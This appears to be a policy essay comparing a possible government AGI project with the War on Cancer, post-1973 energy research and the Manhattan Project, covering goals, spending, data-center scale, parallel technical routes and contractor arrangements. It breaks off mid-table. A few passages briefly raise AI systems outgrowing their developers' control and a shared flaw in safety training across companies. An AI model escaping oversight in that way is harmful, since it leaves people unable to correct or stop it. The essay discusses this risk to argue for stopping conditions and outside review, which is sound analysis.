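The ill-defined goal most clearly hurt planning. The Act called for a five-year plan, so the cancer institute assembled about 250 scientists in 40 panels, and they produced seven volumes. Rettig found that the plan helped officials explain the program to Congress but hardly affected how they ran it day to day. This is unsurprising, because almost any competent study of cancer would have served one of the plan's seven broad objectives. The institute's managers had no test comparable to Groves's, which was whether a proposal would produce fissile material sooner.

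The National Cancer Institute's most ambitious directed program looked for viruses that cause cancer in people, in order to make vaccines against them. In 1974 an outside committee under the biologist Norman Zinder concluded that scientists understood the disease too poorly for vaccines to be a sensible objective. The committee also complained that the officials who ran the program dominated the choice of contractors, and that some contractors helped review proposals. The institute then tightened its reviews. Outsiders could therefore identify poor management even without a clear way to tell when the program had met its goal. It was much harder to judge whether virus research deserved more money than, say, research on industrial chemicals that cause cancer, which got little attention until 1974.

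A strict manager might have closed the virus work, and that would have been a mistake. Within ten years of the Act, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop discovered, by studying a virus that gives chickens tumors, that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer. This discovery opened up much of modern cancer research, although it was not a vaccine and nobody had planned it. A program with a loose goal can continue work like this, but it will also continue a lot of work that leads nowhere, and the two may be hard to tell apart for years.

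Stopping the cancer program was even harder. In 1971 its supporters argued that recent progress justified more money. By 1977, with no cure in sight, Schmidt was calling for patience and steady support, according to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*. Supporters had now used both rapid and slow progress as reasons to continue. The program did a great deal of good in the following decades, so this doesn't mean Congress should have ended it, but it could have continued just as long if it had done very little.

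People who disagree about the goal can also reach opposite verdicts on the same record. Wellerstein suggests that the War on Cancer seems a failure because cancer still kills so many people, but that this judgment may be unfair. The National Cancer Institute's *The 1971 National Cancer Act*, written in the late 1990s, grants that cancer proved far more complex than legislators had imagined, but calls their original vision "largely realized". It describes that vision as a broad national program to speed up research and bring the results to patients. That goal is much easier than conquering cancer by 1976, and the institute could meet most of it just by operating and spending its budget well.

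### Energy research after 1973

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 led to another large program with a loose aim. President Jimmy Carter compared the effort to war, and Congress reorganized federal energy research twice in four years, the second time by creating the Department of Energy in 1977. The department's aims of diverse supply, a clean environment and marketable products could conflict. For example, turning the country's plentiful coal into liquid fuel would reduce the need for foreign oil, but the process was dirty and expensive.

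The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body created in 1980, supported large synthetic fuel plants that private companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service attributes the closure to lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Some critics also thought the period's large energy demonstration projects were too elaborate and too loosely connected to existing research or the market.

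The corporation is only partly an example of an ill-defined goal. Its technical aim was clearer than the cancer program's, because anyone could see whether a plant was producing fuel. But the fuel was worth making only while oil was expensive, and oil prices had fallen sharply by 1986. That gave the government a reason to stop that it never had with the cancer program. However, the price of oil was a poor guide to the country's long-term needs. Funding for most of the department's energy research also fell steadily through the 1980s, including work that might have been useful when oil prices rose again after 2004. If a government can't tell from the research when to stop, it may stop for largely unrelated reasons.

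### Does the lesson apply to AI?

AI has advanced faster than most experts predicted, even though its developers have never agreed on what AGI is, so a vague goal doesn't necessarily slow research. Developers have plenty of ways to tell whether this month's model is better than last month's. They can run thousands of tests in a day, and customers pay for partial improvements. Cancer researchers need at least five years to measure five-year survival, and a reduction in smoking can take decades to show up fully in the death rate. Energy researchers got quicker feedback from the market, but it changed with the price of oil.

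A precise goal would not have made cancer research much faster either, because the difficulty of the biology limited progress. If Congress had ordered the institute to cure pancreatic cancer by 1976, everyone would have understood the order, and the institute would have failed. Even now, only 13% of patients survive five years, up from 4% in the mid-1990s, and Siegel and colleagues attribute part of that improvement to scans that find milder tumors by chance. But a clear failure in 1976 would have given Congress a reason to ask whether the money should go elsewhere.

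An ill-defined goal would therefore affect control over an AGI project's direction and end point more than its speed. Officials ordered to "reach AGI" would have to divide money among larger training runs, research on making models more reliable, and helping agencies use existing models. Each choice fits some definition of AGI or some reason for wanting it. Managers would probably favor whatever raised the most visible score, much as the cancer program favored the search for a cure over prevention. The project could advance very quickly and still produce mostly things the government did not especially need.

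The inability to stop could also do more harm in AI. Funding cancer research for a year too long wastes money, but the damage could be much worse if the government keeps pushing for more capable AI systems after their developers can no longer control them. Under a vague order to win a race, nobody is responsible for noticing when that happens. A precise goal would help only if it included conditions for stopping. A goal of scoring 95 on a test, for example, is precise but doesn't require developers to stop if the system becomes dangerous at 80.

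Congress could fund a program with no defined endpoint if it arranged in advance to check whether the program was moving in the right direction. In 1977 Rettig proposed that Congress publish yearly cancer survival figures independently of the cancer institute and begin planning a critical review for the program's tenth year. For an AGI project, outside evaluators could choose the measures and safety limits before the money was spent, and funding could lapse unless Congress voted to renew it after seeing the results. The reviews would need to come much more often than every ten years, because the best AI agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, roughly as long as Congress took to turn the Senate panel's report into the National Cancer Act.

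## Was the Manhattan Project mainly science or mainly industry?

Most of the Manhattan Project's money and labor went into factories, although it is best known for its physicists. Brookings breaks down the $1.89 billion the project had spent by the end of 1945.

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| K-25 uranium plant, Oak Ridge | 512 | 27% |
| Y-12 uranium plant, Oak Ridge | 478 | 25% |
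| Rest of Oak Ridge | 199 | 11% |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials and heavy water | 130 | 7% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, accounted for about 84% of the project's spending. Wellerstein puts their share at around 80%. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, also arrives at 80%, because he adds to the total $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent on adapting bombers and training crews. Los Alamos and the other research together cost about 8%. About two-thirds of the project's spending went on building facilities and a third on running them.

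The workforce followed a similar pattern. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret Army personnel report to show that contractors had hardly anyone on the project in late 1942 but 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. At most a couple of thousand of them were at Los Alamos. Ord calculates that construction took about two-thirds of all working time. Conditions were so bad that about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, with three resigning for every one dismissed. Contractors had to keep hiring to replace them, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, nearly four times the peak workforce.

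### Why the bomb needed factories

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which could fuel a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are isotopes, versions of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Chemical reactions depend on electrons, and both isotopes have the same number, so refiners could not separate them chemically. They had to use the difference in weight, and a uranium-238 atom is only about 1.3% heavier.

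The Y-12 plant used magnets to exploit this difference. Its machines sent a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes landed in different places. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California had separated micrograms (millionths of a gram) of uranium-235 this way, according to the Department of Energy's history of the plant. A bomb needed tens of kilograms, roughly ten billion times as much, so the Army had to install hundreds of the machines. By the end of 1945, Y-12 had cost almost 1,200 times the $400,000 that government advisers had recommended for Lawrence's work in December 1941.

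The K-25 plant forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed slightly faster. Each barrier separated very little, so the gas had to pass through many in series. Ord found that construction made up 89% of the plant's cost.

Plutonium avoided the problem of separating isotopes but created others. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 atoms absorb neutrons and then decay into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium with ordinary chemical reactions. But a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium to run, and the American plutonium program used about 500 tonnes of uranium and 2,000 tonnes of exceptionally pure graphite. The used fuel was so radioactive that operators had to run the separation plant by remote control, watching on an early form of closed-circuit television.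 Even so, Ord estimates that the uranium-235 process cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs.

The uranium bomb was easy to design compared with all this, so its completion date depended mainly on how soon Oak Ridge could supply the uranium.

### Land, power and silver

In September 1942, Groves approved the purchase of 59,000 acres of Tennessee farmland for the Oak Ridge site, according to the Nuclear Museum. Planners expected about 13,000 people to live there, but by the end of the war Oak Ridge was the fifth-largest town in the state. According to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, contractors broke ground at Y-12 in February 1943 and soon built faster than engineers could produce blueprints. They needed 38 million board feet of lumber and never had enough skilled workers.

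In August 1945, its busiest month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, an average of 269 megawatts. Cameron Reed, working from the records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, puts this at about 0.9% of national generation, far below the one-seventh that many accounts, including Gosling's, report. Oak Ridge's share of the capacity of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that supplied it, was about an eighth. Reed suspects that Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who first published the one-seventh claim, was thinking of that share. Even 0.9% was very large for one site, and most of the electricity went to the Y-12 plant. By the end of July 1945, Y-12 had consumed about 100 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb released.

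Y-12's magnets also needed enormous coils, and copper was scarce during the war, so the Army borrowed 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* describes how contractors melted the bars and cast them into coils and heavy conductors between October 1942 and September 1944. Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* values the silver at $600 million, more than the plant cost. Nearly all of it went back after the war, but the last 67 tons stayed until 1970 in machines that separated isotopes for medical research. The project's accounts therefore understate the resources it used, because a wartime government could lend it things that no company could have bought.

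### Science was cheap but scarce

The budget is a poor guide to how much the science mattered. Ord distinguishes "insight", which a few very talented people can supply quickly, from "grind", which takes large amounts of money and labor. Scientists' pay was a small expense, but even with unlimited money no country could have found many more first-rate physicists before the war ended.

The two bombs also needed different mixtures of scientific insight and industrial effort. The uranium bomb was mostly an industrial problem. For the plutonium bomb, making the material was relatively simple, but the design was very hard because explosives had to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Ord thinks this design would probably not have been ready in time without the expertise of John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

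A scientific error badly set back Germany's reactor program. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They never found the error and relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Better graphite measurements would have cost almost nothing compared with Hanford. The error was not the only reason Germany failed to build a bomb, but a bigger budget would not by itself have corrected it.

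### What AI companies are building

AI development has a similar industrial side. Companies train and run their models in data centers, which are warehouses full of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical large data center costs $44 billion for each gigawatt of power its servers can use. About $30 billion of that pays for computing hardware, and the rest covers the building, electrical equipment, cooling, construction labor and land. By that estimate, a one-gigawatt data center costs more than the entire Manhattan Project did, even after adjusting for inflation.

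Epoch AI has also modeled the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center, spreading the purchase of equipment over its useful life. The total is about $8.5 billion, of which servers account for 60%, according to *The finances of AI*. On the model's assumptions about use and prices, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. But power can be hard to get quickly. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that power plants of more than three gigawatts take around five years to build. Berg and Ho think a government could shorten the wait by giving the project priority access to gas plants that utilities already plan to build.

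Chips also age quickly. The yearly cost in Epoch's model rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep replacing its most expensive equipment, whereas most of K-25's cost came before it produced anything.

The largest data centers use far more power than Oak Ridge did. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and similar evidence. About one in five estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.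 Oak Ridge's power lines could carry 310 megawatts at the site's wartime peak, less than a third of New Carlisle's capacity.

Oak Ridge nevertheless used a larger share of the country's electricity. The United States now generates roughly 16 times as much electricity as it did in 1945, so New Carlisle at full power would use about 0.2% of current generation. AI's demand comes from many such sites and is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the total at tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State uses, and reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

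### How AI spending compares with the Manhattan Project's

The Manhattan Project spent $939 million in 1944, its most expensive year, or about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). The Congressional Research Service gives the same share for Apollo's peak year. In mid-2025, 0.4% of GDP was about $122 billion, according to Berg and Ho. If the economy has since grown by about 5% in dollar terms, to around $32 trillion, the same share is now roughly $130 billion.

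*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the capital spending that the four largest data center builders announced for 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. As a share of the economy, the total of $720–740 billion is more than five times what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year. The companies spent over $210 billion between July and September. At that rate, they take about eight weeks to spend the same share of the economy as the project did in its peak year.

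That comparison overstates spending on AI. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that these companies' capital spending includes things unrelated to AI. Amazon, for instance, also builds delivery warehouses. The totals also cover worldwide spending, and Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of it takes place in the United States. But companies increasingly lease data centers from others, and the capital spending figures can miss much of that cost.

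Epoch AI's Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, avoids most of these problems by starting from national statistics instead of company accounts. The estimate adds up data center construction, networking equipment, and computer spending above its pre-boom trend. By this method, AI-related investment in the United States was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

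| Spending | Share of US GDP | Amount in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| AI-related investment in the US, early 2026 | 0.8% | about $260 billion a year |
| Four companies' worldwide plans for 2026 | 2.3% | $720–740 billion |

The 0.8% figure is the fairest comparison with the historical programs, and it is twice their peak. It is probably too low by now. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies spent over 50% more in the third quarter than in the first. If AI investment in the United States grew at a similar pace, it has since passed 1% of GDP.

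The scale of private spending on AI weakens a common argument for a Manhattan Project for AI, which is that only a government can raise enough money. That was true of the bomb in 1942, because no company would have built Oak Ridge on its own. Today, a government that spent the Manhattan Project's peak share on AI would add less than a fifth to what four companies already plan to spend.

A government might achieve more by pooling existing chips. In July 2025, Berg and Ho considered a project that spent $244 billion a year, which they estimated was the same share of the economy as NASA's budget at Apollo's height. They found that this would buy about as much computing power as American customers were already on course to buy from Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. But the project could use those chips for one training run instead of dividing them among competitors. Berg and Ho estimated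 that pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. They also noted that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and extra chips may not shorten that time much.

### How far the industrial comparison holds

The Manhattan Project needed huge plants, scarce materials and a great deal of electricity, and its equipment cost far more than the research behind it. The same is true of AGI development. Neither fits the picture of a few hundred brilliant people in an isolated laboratory. But the plants of the 1940s had a single purpose. Y-12 made uranium-235 for one customer, and nobody else had a use for it. Y-12's *USAEC, David Lilienthal and Oak Ridge* recounts that operators put the plant's separation units on standby after the war, and most of them never ran again. K-25 and Hanford kept running, but for many years they still mainly produced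 material for the same government's weapons.

A company can use a data center to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, or to do both at once. Many data centers have nothing to do with the race to AGI. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI developers. If a government canceled an AGI project, its data centers would still be useful to businesses, hospitals and universities for as long as the chips stayed competitive. That makes the investment less risky than the one in Oak Ridge, and helps explain why private companies are willing to make it.

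Private funding can also dry up, as Groves's did not. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* on October 31 that worry over AI spending had helped cause a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies. In June, Epoch AI had projected that capital spending at five of the largest builders would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. These companies can borrow to cover the difference, but only while lenders expect AI to earn the money back. Groves did not need to persuade lenders, since Ord calculates that the whole bomb project cost about as much as nine days of the American war effort.

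Chips also differ from uranium in that a company with half as many can still train a model, though training will take longer or the model will be weaker. The Army could not have built a uranium bomb with half the uranium-235 it needed.

The Army also controlled the plants that made its scarce material, while AI companies buy theirs from a long chain of suppliers, many of them abroad. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. The priority rating that the U.S.-China Commission proposed could move an AI project ahead of other customers in the United States but could not compel a South Korean factory to expand.

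## Can rival technical routes be pursued in parallel, as they were for the bomb?

Oak Ridge and Hanford cost so much partly because the government paid for several ways of making fissile material at once. It did so because nobody knew in 1942 which would work, or which would work soonest. Economists call this strategy a parallel approach. Several companies are already trying to build AGI, but that helps in the same way only if their methods differ.

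### The choice of 1942

In July 1941, a British committee told the Americans that a bomb was feasible and recommended a single route, gaseous diffusion, which the K-25 plant later used. The committee dismissed the alternatives, including plutonium, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

By the following May, American scientists were working on four routes: gaseous diffusion, Lawrence's electromagnetic method, reactors to make plutonium, and the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the outer wall. Conant wrote to Bush that the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could separate their finishing dates by six months or a year. Dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable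 uncertainty*). On May 23, the scientists in charge recommended pushing all four toward production. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) puts the expected cost of each route at about $100 million.

Expert rankings of the routes kept changing. In December 1941 the favorites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. By the fall of 1942 Lawrence's electromagnetic method was ahead, and the scientific committee considered giving it all the money until Conant talked them out of it. The centrifuge had fallen to last place because the test models vibrated so badly that parts kept breaking, and in November Groves and his advisers dropped it from their production plans. They also ranked gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic plant and the first reactor. Within weeks, a review committee under Warren Lewis put gaseous diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence could make enough uranium-235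 to matter. On December 28, Roosevelt approved full-scale diffusion and plutonium plants and a medium-sized electromagnetic one.

The British committee and Lewis were right about gaseous diffusion in the long run. It became the only method the United States used during the Cold War, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. But it needed metal barriers with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, and manufacturers did not work out how to make them until late 1944. A program that relied on gaseous diffusion alone would probably have had no bomb by the summer of 1945. Even the centrifuge eventually succeeded, and Scherer notes that poorer countries came to prefer it.

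### How the uranium routes became one

Neither of the big uranium plants could do its job alone. At Y-12, rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils, and Groves shut down the first set of machines in December 1943. K-25 still had no usable barrier. By late summer 1943, Groves had stopped expecting K-25 to produce bomb-grade uranium and planned to feed its partly enriched output into Y-12.

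In April 1944, Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, a method that government scientists had rejected in 1940 and again in 1942. Lighter molecules tend to drift toward heat, so when a uranium compound fills the narrow gap between a steam-heated tube and a water-cooled one, slightly more uranium-235 collects on the hot side. Philip Abelson had been developing the method for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. Abelson's plant had 100 columns, each built from such a pair of tubes, and Groves ordered a plant called S-50 with 2,142. S-50 sent its first product to Y-12 by the end of October 1944, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*.

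From April 1945, S-50 fed K-25, which fed Y-12. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* gives the enrichment at each stage.

| Stage | Method | Share of uranium-235 in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | none | 0.7% |
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | up to 0.9% |
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | 1.1%, then 7%, then 23% as more of the plant opened |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic separation | up to 90% |

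S-50 enriched uranium only slightly, but this gave each ton about a quarter more uranium-235. Y-12 could process only so much uranium at a time, so the richer feed should have raised its output by roughly the same proportion. Uranium enriched to 7% held ten times as much uranium-235 per ton as natural uranium.

Lenfle points out that this worked because every plant made the same substance at a different level of enrichment. Managers could connect the plants by shipping uranium between them, without redesigning the methods. Plutonium could not be part of this chain, so it remained a separate route to a bomb and needed its own design.

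### From the gun to implosion

Los Alamos worked on several bomb designs at once. The gun design fired one piece of fissile material into another, and scientists expected it to work with both uranium and plutonium. Oppenheimer gave it priority but assigned a small group to implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

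The plutonium gun failed because of a property that scientists could not measure properly in 1942. Plutonium nuclei sometimes split on their own, a process called spontaneous fission, and release neutrons. These neutrons can start the chain reaction before the gun has brought the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb then blows itself apart with little force. The first plutonium samples were microscopic and came from a particle accelerator. Reactor-made plutonium reached Los Alamos in April 1944 and had five times as much spontaneous fission. Further tests confirmed this, and by July Oppenheimer and Groves accepted that the plutonium gun would never work. According to Lenfle, they had no bomb design that could use the plutonium, and too little uranium for the design they did have.

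Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, but he hedged the decision. On July 18, 1944, he told Groves that the laboratory should close down the plutonium gun work in a way that would let it resume at any time in the next month with no more than a month lost. The implosion group had been studying the problem for over a year, but scientists probably did not settle the final design until February 28, 1945, less than five months before the Trinity test. If they had started from nothing in July 1944, the United States would probably have had only the uranium bomb in August 1945.

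### Nelson's economics and Lenfle's history

The classic economic argument for parallel work comes from Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended it when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

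In a 1961 paper, which Scherer reviews, Nelson used the example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good (a 40% chance) or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, and finishing a poor one another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has one. Nelson also assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month. The table follows from these assumptions.

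| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype is worth more than it costs because it makes the Air Force much less likely to be stuck with a poor design. The third is worth building only because it saves time, and the fourth is not worth building.

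Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes in sequence, moving to the next only if the last is poor, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Parallel work is therefore mainly a way to save time. Scherer would also measure the cost of delay by the benefits lost while waiting, so a more valuable result justifies more parallel routes.

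Some of the Manhattan Project's decisions fit Nelson's model well. Engineers compared helium and water as coolants for the Hanford reactors and chose water before building anything at full scale. But Groves skipped pilot plants for the uranium methods and built production plants, rather than cheap prototypes, for several routes at once. This made sense only because of the belief that a few months could decide the war.

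Lenfle, who studies project management, sees another problem with models like Nelson's, which assume that a manager starts with a list of options, learns more about each and then picks one. In October 1942, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25% or 50%, but they told him they were right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

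Lenfle argues that parallel routes give managers more ways to respond to difficulties they cannot foresee. Groves and Oppenheimer moved staff from the gun design to implosion, combined uranium enrichment methods that had been rivals, and added thermal diffusion late. Nelson's model included none of these moves, and a project with only one route could have made few of them.

This account of the bomb is convincing but slightly too neat. Lenfle dates the change from competing methods to combined ones to the summer of 1944, but according to the Department of Energy's history, Groves was planning to combine them a year earlier. One famous success also can't show how often parallel work is worthwhile. In *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2020) found that Bush's wartime research office often funded rival approaches to the same problem, especially in medicine. They cautiously suggest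 that this mattered most where speed was important and nobody knew what the solution would be.

### The arithmetic of shared flaws

If a project has n independent routes, each with a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With four routes at 50% each, all four fail one time in 16, so the chance of success is about 94%.

The formula assumes that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared flaw would make all four routes fail, and that without the flaw each has a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 70% of 94%, or about 66%. Doubling the number of routes to eight would raise this to just under 70%, and adding more could never take it above 70%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would raise it to about 80% with only the original four.

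The routes to fissile material were fairly independent. Faulty barriers at K-25 had nothing to do with dirty oil at Y-12 or the reactors at Hanford. But every plant depended on the same uncertain estimates of how much material a bomb needed. Theorists doubled their estimate during 1942, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimated. If the true amount had been ten times higher, all the plants would have been too small.

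Parallel work also raises the chance of an accident, by the same formula. If four AI projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 19%.

### How different are the AI companies' methods?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies already duplicate much of each other's work, but their methods are much more alike than those used at K-25 and Y-12. Most leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017.

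Leading open-weight models increasingly settled on one broad design during 2024 and 2025, according to The Integrated Intelligence's *At the base, the architecture wars are over*. This design combines forms of attention that need less computation with a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the network run for each piece of text. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that more than 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 used a mixture of experts.

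The strongest closed models are harder to be sure about because their developers publish little about how they work. The Integrated Intelligence says only that people widely believe these models follow the same recipe. The evidence is weak, since The Integrated Intelligence is a commentator's newsletter and Dubach's article is on a personal blog.

AI developers do take some different technical routes. ByteByteGo's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude* explains that Google trained its Gemini models on text, images and sound together from the start, while OpenAI's original GPT-4 handled images through a separate system. Some developers have also tried state-space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of comparing all its parts. These once looked like a rival to transformers, but developers now mostly use them as components of hybrid models such as Jamba and Qwen3-Next. Thermal diffusion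 similarly became one stage of a combined process at Oak Ridge, but Groves had to order that combination, while AI developers combined their methods without a central order.

Most of these differences are more like the choice between two versions of Lawrence's machine than the choice between his machine and a reactor. Even a different architecture might not make a route independent, because companies train on much of the same text. Willison (2024) quoted one OpenAI researcher's impression that models trained on the same data for long enough end up nearly the same, whatever their design. But companies have since put more effort into later rounds of training, where they can choose different tasks to reward. This may help explain why different companies' models lead in different subjects.

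If language models could not invent new explanations, as Zahavy's argument about abduction suggests, every company that relies on them would meet the same limit. A weakness in the usual ways of training models to behave safely could also affect all the companies. Nobody knows how likely such a shared flaw is, and the 30% in the example is only an illustration. Existing methods have continued to succeed, which makes a technical dead end look less likely than it did a few years ago. That success is weaker evidence about whether those methods will keep more capable systems under control.

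### Would a merger keep the routes apart?

No government has merged the frontier firms, so how a merger would affect technical diversity is a matter of judgment. Lenfle's analysis offers one argument for a merger, since he considers it essential to have a powerful manager who can see the whole project. Groves could move money and people between routes and join plants together. Rival companies keep many of their results secret, so they may repeat each other's failures without knowing it. A single manager could assign each team a different method.

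However, pooling chips is attractive because it allows larger training runs, and dividing the chips among four methods would give those up. A manager with a deadline would probably put nearly all the chips into transformers, which already work, just as the scientific committee in 1942 was tempted to put everything into Lawrence's method.

The history of thermal diffusion is another reason for caution. The officials running the bomb effort had rejected it twice, and it was available in 1944 only because Abelson had kept working on it outside their control. If they had merged all uranium research into one program, he might well have had to stop. A merged AGI project would probably pursue fewer methods unless it reserved money for alternatives or some researchers stayed outside it.

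The project could also follow Nelson's advice by testing many methods cheaply and pooling its chips only for the best. This suits AI better than it suited uranium, because a small training run costs a tiny fraction of what a large one does. But some methods might outperform others only at a large scale, so small tests could eliminate methods that would have turned out best.

Chessen and Martell propose using public money to support methods that the market neglects. They think private investment leans too heavily toward transformers for generative AI, and that the alternatives might lead to more effective AGI. Funding them would also make China less likely to surprise the United States by succeeding with a different method.

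The arithmetic supports this proposal. In the example with a shared flaw, a fifth route of the same kind would raise the chance of success only from about 66% to 68%, while an unrelated route with just a 20% chance of working would raise it to 72.5%.

Such a route would be hard to find, and it would be hard to know when to give up on it. Chessen and Martell do not name one. Any neglected method would start far behind transformers, which have had years of work and enormous investment, so a low score would not show whether the method was a dead end or merely undeveloped. Officials could learn more from how quickly a method improves as it gets more computing power. They would also need to decide how long to wait, since the centrifuge was a bad choice for a bomb in 1945 but had become a good one a few decades later.

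## What changes when private firms already lead?

Companies built and ran the Manhattan Project's uranium plants, but the government owned them all, so Groves could join rival plants into one process. Companies also did most of the building for NASA. Like both projects, AI development relies on private firms, but these firms also choose the goal, raise the money and own the result.

### DuPont's one-dollar fee

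In the fall of 1942, Groves wanted DuPont, an explosives and chemical company, to build and run the plutonium plants. OSTI's *DuPont Company*, part of a Department of Energy history of the project, describes how he won it over. On October 31, he told company officials that no other firm could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They hesitated, because a nuclear chain reaction was far outside their experience and they were already short of engineers. After a week reviewing the research in Chicago, DuPont's experts thought regular production might begin in 1945 if every assumption proved correct, but they considered the odds poor.

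DuPont took the job anyway, under a cost-plus contract, in which the government repays a firm's costs and adds a fee. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders limited the fee to one dollar to avoid facing that charge again. The government received all patent rights and agreed to cover any losses or liabilities. In return for taking the job, DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, with the Chicago scientists subordinate to it.

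The government could replace even DuPont at Hanford because it owned the reactors and the patents. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another operator, and it turned down a plea from the secretary of war to stay beyond October 1946. General Electric took over, and Hanford kept making plutonium.

These terms were unusually favorable to the government. David Lloyd Kreeger, a lawyer writing soon after the war, found that private industry kept most of the patents from federal research, while the government got only a license to use the inventions. But on the bomb project, the president directed officials to secure the patents. They added a clause to later contracts that assigned patents to the government, and began renegotiating older contracts. DuPont accepted the same conditions, including the one-dollar fee, when it agreed in 1950 to build a plant for hydrogen bomb materials, according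 to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of Apollo's Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the lunar lander, all for ordinary fees. At the program's height, about ten contractor employees worked on it for every NASA employee. But NASA set the requirements and approved the designs, and the law that created the agency gave the government ownership of contractors' inventions unless NASA waived it. A company that fell out with NASA had no other customer for its Apollo work.

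### What the firms hold now

The federal government created the demand for the bomb and the Moon rocket, paid for the work and owned the results, while private firms and their customers fill those roles for the leading AI models.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Frontier AI in 2026 |
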